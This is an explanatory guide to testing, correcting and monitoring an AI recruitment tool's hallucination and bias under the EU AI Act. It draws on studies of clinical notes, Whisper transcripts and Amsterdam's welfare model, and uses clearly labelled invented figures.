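The share of summaries that a detector flags can differ from the share that contain hallucinations. In the example, the detector flags 7.25% of summaries, although only 3% are faulty. The company can correct for this if it knows that the detector flags 80% of faulty summaries and 5% of sound ones: (0.0725 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03. But it can learn those two percentages only by testing the detector on summaries that people have labelled.

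The labelled sample should be drawn at random from realistic use and be large enough for the confidence interval to show whether the tool meets its limit. Sampling only flagged summaries would overstate the hallucination rate, and leaving out long or badly formatted CVs would understate it.

Before labelling starts, the company needs an annotation guide that settles borderline cases, such as whether five years of work in London support "fluent English", whether "almost ten years" is acceptable for nine years and four months, and whether leaving out a hobby counts as an omission. Reviewers should label a practice set, discuss their disagreements and improve the guide before they see the real test.

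Two reviewers should then label each summary separately. Because faults are rare, the reviewers can agree on most summaries largely by chance. Suppose they check 1,000 summaries, both flag the same 20, and each flags another 10 that the other passes. They agree on 98%, but two people who each flagged 3% at random would agree on about 94%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved: (0.98 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or 0.66. The company should report kappa alongside the raw agreement and have a third person settle the 20 disputed cases.

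The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. If they worked independently and every flag was correct, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 20, or 45. Together they found 40, so both missed about five.

Sorting faults into classes by severity keeps a wrong month from counting the same as an invented degree. For the recruitment tool, a fault could be major if it might change whether the recruiter invites a candidate, and minor otherwise. Reviewers need examples of each class in the guide.

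Refusals can also distort the error rate. If the tool declines to summarise 100 of 1,000 CVs and 18 of the remaining 900 summaries are faulty, the rate is 2.0% of the summaries written or 1.8% of the CVs submitted. The company should report the first figure together with the 10% refusal rate, because declining every difficult CV could otherwise make the tool look more reliable. Short outputs can lower the error rate in a similar way, so Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each answer, regardless of its length.

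### A study of clinical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) applied many of these steps to notes of medical consultations. It reports 18 experiments with different instructions and ways of producing the notes, each run on 25 consultation transcripts. Most of the notes came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Fifty doctors annotated the notes, for £5 a note, after completing training and answering a questionnaire correctly.

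Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript to find hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript with the note to find relevant omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was classed as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
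| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely to be dangerous than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one. A test for invented text alone would therefore have missed most of the serious errors.

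Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 negated a clinically relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a condition a cause that the transcript did not support. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan for further treatment, which other staff may follow without having heard the consultation.

The 1.47% is a share of sentences. The average note had 29 sentences, so about 35% of notes would contain invented information if errors occurred independently. AI Health Pulse's *how probabilistic drafting is reshaping clinical accountability* reports that in an American study of emergency department summaries, 42% contained invented information, 47% left out relevant details and 33% had no errors.

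Changes to the instructions had large effects. Between two versions, major inventions fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another experiment, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 when the model had to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. With only 25 notes per experiment, chance could explain the smaller changes, but it could hardly explain the rise from 4 to 25.

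Notes that doctors wrote themselves had slightly more invented statements and fewer omissions than the model's. This comparison helps in judging acceptable risk, but the study has weaknesses as evidence about a product. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first set of instructions. They tested one language model, and the main text does not report how often the doctors agreed with each other.

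### Invented speech in transcripts

Speech recognition can also hallucinate, which matters for a tool that scores video interviews from a transcript. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues studied OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper in 2023, using 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

Researchers looked for hallucinations in speech transcripts by transcribing the same recordings twice, a few weeks apart. They selected cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. One speaker had said only a few words about bread and peanut butter, and each transcript continued with a different invented recipe. Hallucinated passages appeared in transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with hallucinations,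 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim to authority.

The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the length of recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others, and hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses. A job applicant who speaks haltingly in an interview would therefore be at greater risk of getting a transcript with sentences she never said.

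Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any invention that is the same in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low. When they tried the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced inventions, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. OpenAI had updated Whisper in the meantime, but part of the drop may be chance, since the researchers had selected recordings that Whisper had already got wrong. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. However, the comparison provides little evidence about where those services fail, because the recordings were chosen for Whisper's failures.

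More recent tests often use recordings without speech, so any text in the transcript is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on their own test set and found that a simple probe could detect signs of hallucination in the model's activations. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other speech models produced text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings. These rates do not predict how often models hallucinate in normal interviews, but they show that providers should include silence and background noise in their tests.

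### What rates do newer language models have?

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the task. *HalluHard* tests models on deliberately difficult questions over several turns of conversation. Without web search, 53.8% of the checked output from GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and 60.0% of that from Claude Opus 4.5 contained a hallucination. With search, the figures fell to 38.2% and 30.2%.

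On research questions, the two models with search cited a missing or wrong source in 6% to 7% of claims. But the source did not support the claim in 52% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus 4.5. The recruitment tool's safeguard, which links each qualification to a line of the CV, could fail in the same way, so testers have to read the line as well as check that the link works.

Newer models can do very well on a narrower task. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) uses 204 questions to test whether a model will make up evidence for figures that do not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. The test resembles asking for a degree that a CV does not mention, so it could help the company choose a language model. A model with a perfect score on 204 questions could still have a true error rate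 above 1%.

Medical results vary even more. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study on stroke patients, the average hallucination rate was 33.6% for single models and 20.6% for several models working together. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, in which only two tested their systems on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. A provider cannot responsibly rely on these published rates and has to measure the rate of its own system.

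### Does ISO/IEC 23282 cover hallucination?

A common method would make hallucination rates easier to compare. The obvious place for one is ISO/IEC 23282, the draft international standard on evaluating language systems, but its published scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention hallucination. The scope covers how to select, carry out and interpret evaluation methods, with requirements for the metrics and the technical resources testers use.

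The draft is meant to assess "functional suitability", or whether a system's results are good enough for its task. An invented degree makes a CV summary less suitable, and the contents list described earlier would allow testing for this. The standard should therefore be usable for hallucination, but nothing in its scope indicates that it will include a definition, a specific test or a limit. The software company would still have to decide whether "fluent English" counts as an invention when the CV mentions only five years in London.

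## What happens when a test fails or the model changes?

A failed test should stop a release. The provider then has to find the cause, correct it without breaking something else, and check whether the version customers already use has the same fault. A provider that builds on another company's language model faces similar work whenever that company changes the model. As before, all figures for the recruitment tool are invented.

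### From a failed test to a release decision

The software company has rewritten the tool's instructions for version 3.3. Reviewers check 1,000 summaries and find an invented qualification in nine, when the limit is five. The AI Act prescribes no steps for this situation, but Article 17 requires written procedures for design control, testing and managing changes. A workable procedure could run as follows:

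1. Record the fault, with the nine CVs and summaries and the versions of the model, instructions and test data.
2. Contain it by blocking version 3.3 and running the same test on version 3.2, which employers already use.
3. Find the cause.
4. Choose a remedy and write down why.
5. Retest everything the remedy could affect.
6. Decide whether to release, and record who decided.

Article 20 covers systems already on the market, so the check on version 3.2 determines whether it applies. In the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, a provider with reason to consider that such a system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include switching off copies that customers already use. The company relies on its error limit to show that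 it meets the Act, so if a live version exceeds that limit, the company has reason to consider that the system does not conform. The company could switch off the summaries and leave the scores running, or go back to an older version that passed.

If the fault also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as defined in Article 79(1), the company must investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. If only version 3.3 has the fault, no customer is affected, so the company can deal with it internally.

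To find the cause, the testers change one thing at a time. They restore the old instructions and run each of the nine CVs ten times, since one correct run could be luck. In seven of the CVs, the applicant started a master's degree but never finished it, and a new instruction to "state the highest degree" makes the tool report it as completed. The other two faults come from jumbled columns in the extracted text, so they need a separate entry and remedy.

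Correcting the instruction might reduce inventions but increase omissions, so the testers repeat both counts, along with the tests of scores, consistency and differences between groups. In the study of clinical notes, a seemingly sensible change to the instructions backfired badly. The retest needs CVs that the developers have not seen. The nine original cases are worth keeping for later versions, but passing them shows only that the tool no longer makes those particular mistakes.

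The person with authority over releases can then approve the version, restrict its use or reject it, but cannot raise the limit to fit the result. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which discusses retrained models, cites similar non-binding guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator. The guidance recommends that manufacturers record a modification that fails its acceptance criteria and not implement it.

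### Correcting bias

Developers can correct bias in the data, during training or in how they use the output. ISO/IEC TS 12791, adopted in Europe as CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024), provides techniques for the whole life cycle, but only for machine learning that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number. It therefore suits the tool's shortlists and scores better than its written summaries. Like the technical report on detecting bias, it gives no presumption of conformity.

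Rebalancing the data can mean adding examples from an underrepresented group or giving some examples more weight. One common formula sets the weight for each combination of group and outcome:

weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of the combination

Suppose 240 of 600 male applicants and 80 of 400 female applicants got an interview, or 32% overall. Each woman who got an interview is given a weight of 1.6, which is women's share of applicants (0.40) times the overall interview rate (0.32), divided by the share of applicants who were women and got an interview (0.08). The same formula gives 0.8 for men who got an interview, 0.85 for women who did not, and about 1.13 for men who did not. In the weighted data, the interview rate is 32% for both groups, so sex, or a proxy for it, is less useful for predicting interviews in a model trained on that data. The formula assumes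 that the original difference should not exist, which would be wrong if it came from a licence the job really requires.

To apply a constraint in training, the developer sets the training program to minimise the model's errors plus a penalty for the gap between groups. A larger penalty narrows the gap but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The software company can't do this to a language model that it licenses, but it could train its own small model this way to calculate the scores.

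Adjusting the cut-offs is the easiest remedy. If too few women score above 70, the company could shortlist women from 68 and keep the men's cut-off at 70. But a woman with 69 points would then get an interview and a man with the same score would not, which is direct discrimination unless one of the narrow exceptions mentioned earlier applies. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women where they were underrepresented. Separate cut-offs for ethnic groups would also require the company to know every live applicant's ethnic origin, which is hard to reconcile with Article 4a's duty to delete such data once the bias is corrected.

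This objection applies less to weighting the training data, because the finished model applies one rule to everyone. But the weighting still uses a protected trait, so a lawyer should review it. The safest remedy is usually to change a criterion for all applicants. If the tool marks applicants down for career breaks and the job does not require unbroken employment, the company can remove that criterion, which also helps men who took parental leave.

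### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried one of these remedies on Smart Check, a system it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home, so being wrongly flagged harmed applicants even if they eventually received benefits. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) are the two fullest accounts. Both come from the same journalistic investigation, for which the city disclosed the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

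The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch nationals and 13.7% of Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

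By another measure, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals. Of the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others had done nothing that warranted investigation. The city also tested its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating. The gap on its chosen measure almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, as had the gap between full-time parents and people without children.

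The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing cases. A live pilot followed in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the city's entry. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating. The bias also reversed, as women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

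In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Its manager had wanted about one more year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The procedure worked in important respects. Testing revealed the first bias before it affected anyone, and monitoring of the pilot revealed the second within months. The city accepted the result despite the money it had spent. A provider could reasonably copy these steps, including the bias test on the human process.

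The tests did not show why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low for a population with far fewer cases worth investigating than the training data, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 12.3% of 800 men and 15.0% of 800 women (invented rates that differ by 22%), a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. When the city later reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Better records would have made the cause easier to investigate.

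Testing also could not settle whether the city should have used such a model at all. According to the Pulitzer Center, a council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The council considered the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide discrimination against migrant women. The city was justified in stopping the pilot because it could not show that the model was fair, but applicants then went back to a process that the city's own tests had found biased.

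### Correcting hallucination

Remedies for hallucination mostly restrict what the language model may write. With retrieval, for example, a search program finds relevant documents and the model must answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial legal research tools that work this way on just over 200 questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or unsupported answers to about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to about 33%. GPT-4, a general model used without retrieval, did so for 43%.

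Those tools date from 2024, but two much newer models still hallucinated in about a third of the checked output in the *HalluHard* test, even with web search. Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong document or because the model misreads the right one. The recruitment tool always receives the applicant's own CV, but the model can still misread it.

Quoting the source is a stronger safeguard for single facts. The tool could copy each qualification word for word, and ordinary software could reject any quotation that does not appear in the CV. This check would not detect a misleading quotation, such as "Master's in engineering" taken from a line that continues "not completed". The company can reduce this risk by having the tool quote whole lines, but it still has to test for omissions.

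The third remedy is to let the tool decline to summarise the CVs it is least confident about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and the tool declines 100 CVs that account for 12 of the faults. The remaining 900 summaries contain eight faults, which lowers the fault rate from 2.0% to 0.9%. With 20,000 CVs a year, recruiters would have to read 2,000 without a summary, which would take 200 hours at six minutes each.

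A tool that declines to answer some questions can still get others wrong. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions from Magesh and colleagues, and still hallucinated on about 17%. Refusals can also create bias. If the recruitment tool declines to answer for 28% of CVs with foreign diplomas and 8% of the rest, applicants with foreign diplomas depend far more on whether a busy recruiter reads the whole CV. The company should therefore compare both refusal rates and error rates between groups.

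The best combination for this tool is to quote qualifications, jobs and dates, decline unreadable files, and keep any free-text assessment short. The assessment needs its own test because it can still contain unsupported praise or criticism.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Article 14 allows human oversight as a safeguard, through features built into the system, measures that the deployer carries out, or both. However, a provider may not be able to rely on the recruiter to catch the remaining faults, because a recruiter who has the power to reject a summary may not notice that it is wrong.

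Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

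In a more recent recruitment experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. When the recommendations favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured those candidates up to 90% of the time. These were not real hiring decisions, but a provider still cannot assume that a recruiter will correct for a biased score.

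The software company can test oversight by planting errors. It gives recruiters 200 summaries, 40 of which contain an invented or missing qualification, and lets them work at their usual speed with the CVs available. If they catch 18 of the 40, the catch rate is 45%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 60%. The company's earlier limit of five wrongful rejections a year was based on recruiters catching half of 100 faulty summaries. If they catch only 31%, the low end of the interval, the same error rate leads to about seven wrongful rejections a year.

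Even this test may overstate how well recruiters catch errors, because one summary in five contains one. In normal use the rate might be one in 200, and recruiters would be less alert. A longer trial with fewer planted errors would be more realistic, but someone would have to correct those errors before any decision about a real applicant.

If the catch rate is too low, the company can change the screen. It could display the relevant line of the CV beside each claim, or hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first impression. It must then repeat the test, since a feature that looks helpful may make no difference. A warning in the instructions is weaker than a change to the screen. Amsterdam planned training and work instructions against automation bias, and its Algorithm Register entry describes several employees handling a case between the flag and the final decision. These measures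 ruled out automatic refusals, but the live model still flagged too many people.

### When the model belongs to another company

The software company controls its instructions and screens, but the supplier controls the language model. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models to give the companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes:

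- the tasks the model is meant for and the permitted uses
- its release date, architecture, size and licence
- the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data and how the supplier prepared them

The list in Annex XII does not include test results for bias or hallucination. Annex XI, which covers the file suppliers keep for the authorities, does mention evaluation and methods for detecting bias. The company can argue that it needs similar information to understand the model's limitations, but relying on that argument would be unwise. Suppliers of free and open-source models whose parameters are public do not have to provide the Annex XII information at all, unless the model poses systemic risks.

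The written agreement under Article 25(4) can fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but for some suppliers other than those of the model itself, and a small company may have little power to negotiate. It should at least ask for:

- a fixed version of the model and the date until which it will be available
- advance notice of changes to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions
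- access to the new version for testing before the switch
- permission to test for accuracy and bias and to show the results to authorities
- prompt information about known faults

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer language models through an online interface. All nine used version names, but only five documented a version that customers could lock. Some names are aliases that companies reassign to new models. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Six had terms that restricted or might restrict benchmarking.

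The study relied on public documents and one person's scoring, which a co-author then checked, so it does not show how often suppliers make unannounced changes. Using a fixed model version also may not keep behaviour constant, because the supplier can still alter filters or the way it routes requests. The same model may also behave differently at another hosting company. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Moving the recruitment tool to another host therefore counts as a change that needs testing.

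Staying on a fixed version only delays a model change, since suppliers eventually retire old models. Before switching, the company should run a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The company gives both versions the same 1,600 new CVs. The old model produces 44 faulty summaries and the new one 40, but only 12 CVs are summarised wrongly by both. The new model has therefore corrected 32 faults and introduced 28. Of the new faults, 18 concern foreign diplomas, a problem for one group of applicants that the lower total does not show.

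To detect unannounced changes to the model, the company can also rerun the same 200 CVs every week and compare the shortlisting decisions with stored results. In the earlier consistency test, two runs differed for about 4% of CVs, so around eight decisions should differ even if the model has not changed. If 20 differ, the company should call the supplier and repeat the full tests.

Testing the tool alone may not be enough. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital in which one system's risk scores set the alarm levels of another. An update makes the first system more accurate but changes what a high score means, and the second system gets worse even though nobody has changed it. An employer that feeds the recruitment tool's scores into other software could have the same problem, so the company should announce any shift in the scores.

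### When does a change need a new assessment?

Every change needs some testing, but only a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change in effect creates a new system. EU machinery law has a comparable rule for unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk.

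The definition sets no threshold for how large the effect on compliance must be. Schnurr considers several changes to a recruitment system, including routine retraining, a lower cut-off and a new underlying language model. He finds that whether a change meets the definition often depends on what the provider planned for in its first assessment. When he wrote in June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question.

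*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify changes by technique, with new instructions, retrieval and minor retraining treated as insubstantial and extensive retraining as substantial. This rule would be easy to apply, but it suits high-risk systems poorly because changing a few words in the instructions can multiply the number of invented facts. It could also invite evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that deployers might change a system through prompts instead of retraining so they can argue that the change is not substantial, even if the effect is the same. A test based on measured effects is closer to the wording of Article 3(23).

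Providers can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Annex IV requires them to describe the planned changes in detail, explain how the system will continue to comply, and include test reports that cover the changes. Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must also describe them. Article 43(4) expressly exempts such changes from a new assessment for systems that keep learning after release. The recruitment tool doesn't, but the definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes, and *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reads it that way for retraining.

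A plan to "update the language model as needed" would be too vague. A better one would name the model family, the tests, the limits and what happens after a failure. On that basis, changes to the tool might be classified as follows, though these classifications are judgements rather than settled law.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New layout that leaves the output and the recruiter's controls unchanged | No | No effect on compliance or purpose |
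| Planned update within the same model family that passes every test | Probably not | The first assessment covered it |
| Unplanned switch to another supplier's model, with different error rates between groups | Probably | It affects accuracy and possible discrimination |
| Employer changes the cut-off within the range in the instructions | Probably not | The provider planned for it |
| Employer adds attendance data and uses the tool to choose staff for promotion | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | New purpose and untested data |

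The table in *Update Opacity* (2026) likewise lists a change of intended purpose as grounds for a new assessment. In the promotion example, the employer would become the provider under Article 25 and would need its own quality management system. The software company would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures.

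The company should document its reasoning even when it decides a change is not substantial. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests recording the date, the responsible person, the stage in the system's life and the justification for each change. The test results should go in the same entry. Without these records, a series of small, apparently harmless updates could produce a tool that nobody has assessed as a whole.

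## How are faults found after release?

The tests described so far take place before a release or around a change to the model. Once employers use the recruitment tool, unfamiliar CVs, jobs and habits can expose faults that no test covered. The provider then depends on logs, regular checks, complaints and figures from employers to find these faults. As before, all figures for the tool are invented.

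### What must the logs hold?

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other high-risk systems have to decide what to record. The Omnibus left the article unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

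CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, should make that easier, although iTeh Standards, an online standards shop, lists the standard's planned publication date as 30 May 2027. In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An "event" can also be an expected change that does not occur, such as when a recruiter rejects someone without opening the CV.

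To investigate a complaint about one applicant, the software company needs more than the version number:

| Log entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time, and versions of the tool, language model, instructions and settings | Identifies the release and any change by the supplier |
| Original CV and the text extracted from it | Separates extraction errors from invention |
| Job advertisement, selection criteria and cut-off | Bias can depend on the employer's own texts |
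| Score and complete summary, as displayed | A second run may give a different result |
| CV line linked to each qualification, and any automatic warning | Shows which safeguard failed |
| Recruiter's corrections, overrides and final choice | Shows whether the fault affected the decision |

With these entries, a reviewer can confirm an invented degree in minutes. Confirming a biased score takes longer because the company would have to rerun the CV with one detail changed, if the old model is still available, or compare the logged scores of many similar applicants.

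### How long should the company keep them?

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For irreversible harm, the draft standard would extend this period until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost interview may well be irreversible, since another person now has the job. Under French law, people can claim damages for discrimination at work for five years after it comes to light, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have no logs left to examine.

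The GDPR, however, forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and these logs contain whole CVs, some of which mention an illness or a trade union. The possibility of a complaint is a weak reason to store every CV for years.

A reasonable compromise is to delete most CVs after a fixed period but keep those involved in a complaint or a quality check. The company could keep the scores, summaries and version numbers for longer under code numbers. It could also store a hash of each CV, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents that no longer matches if the file is altered. If an applicant complains two years later and sends in the original file, a matching hash shows that the tool read that file, and a reviewer can compare it with the stored summary. The summary is still personal data, so the company needs a documented reason for keeping it and a date for deleting it.

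### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that the system still complies. They must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

The original article required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the high-risk rules for recruitment start. That leaves little time to design a plan and negotiate with employers for data, so the company should write its own plan now and compare it with the template later.

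| Signal | Source | Frequency | Trigger for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any fault | 400 random summaries, checked against the CVs | Weekly | 23 or more |
| Invented qualifications | The same 400 | Weekly | 4 or more |
| Shortlisting rates by sex | Totals from each employer | Quarterly | Ratio below 0.90 |
| Changed decisions | 200 stored CVs, run again | Weekly | 20 or more |
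| Corrections and overrides by recruiters | Logs | Monthly | Sharp rise or fall |
| Complaints | Employers and applicants | On arrival | Two confirmed in a month |

The plan also needs a named person for each row who can start an investigation and, if necessary, have the tool switched off.

### A weekly control chart

The first trigger comes from a control chart, a method that Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. It separates ordinary variation from changes that probably have a cause. The company's baseline is 3% faulty summaries, close to the 2.8% in its accuracy declaration. With *p* as the baseline and *n* as the weekly sample, the upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

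*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 0.03 + 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) = 0.056, or 5.6%

In a sample of 400, 5.6% is just over 22 summaries, so 23 or more faulty ones should prompt an investigation. If the true rate is still 3%, chance alone will produce that many in about one week in 380, or once in seven years. The lower limit is 0.4%, so a week with one faulty summary or none should also be investigated, because the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully.

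One employer receives only about 385 CVs a week, so the company has to sample across its customers. If it has fifty customers of similar size, the tool writes about 19,200 summaries a week, and checking 400 of them at six minutes each takes 40 hours.

The chart works well for sudden failures. If a model update doubled the fault rate to 6%, the count would reach 23 in about six of every ten weeks, so the company would probably notice within a fortnight. The chart is much worse at detecting a slow decline. If the rate rose gradually to 4% and stayed there, the count would reach 23 in only about one week in 18. Before that happened, the tool could easily have written 3,500 more faulty summaries than at the old rate.

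A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, reacts faster to small, lasting changes. Each week the company takes the number of faulty summaries, subtracts 14 (halfway between the 12 expected at 3% and the 16 expected at 4%) and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. If the next six counts are 15, 17, 16, 18, 17 and 19, none comes near 23, but the running total goes 1, 4, 6, 10, 13, 18. A company that investigates when the total reaches 15 gets a warning in the sixth week. The baseline must stay fixed, because a company that recalculated it from recent weeks would gradually accept the decline as normal.

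The tool can also exceed its fault limit without triggering an alert on the chart. The company allows faults in at most 4% of summaries, but a week with 20 faulty summaries out of 400, or 5%, triggers no alert. One week's sample is too small to show whether the tool meets the limit, so the company should also compare the fault rate across each quarter's 5,200 checked summaries with the 4% limit.

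An increase in faults affecting a small group may barely change the total. Suppose 40 of the 400 CVs each week list foreign diplomas, and the fault rate for these triples to 9%. The expected weekly total rises only from 12 to 14.4, which would exceed the chart's limit in about one week in fifty. Counted separately over a quarter, the 520 such CVs would be expected to produce 47 faulty summaries, well above the upper limit of 27 for the usual 3% rate, at which about 16 would be expected.

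Invented qualifications need a separate trigger. At the declared rate, the weekly sample would contain about one every two weeks, so four in one week would be at least as surprising as 23 faults of any kind.

### What the provider cannot see

The company can check summaries against CVs on its own, but it doesn't know whom the employer interviewed or hired. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it operates and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the tool.

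These duties do not clearly entitle the provider to regular figures. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and an employer might not want to reveal that it shortlists few women. The provider should therefore specify the figures in the contract as well as in the instructions. Totals are enough for most purposes and avoid exchanging applicants' details.

Even a cooperative employer lacks the most important information, which is how rejected applicants would have performed. It can measure performance only for the people it hires. Similarly, banks cannot observe whether someone they refused would have repaid a loan.

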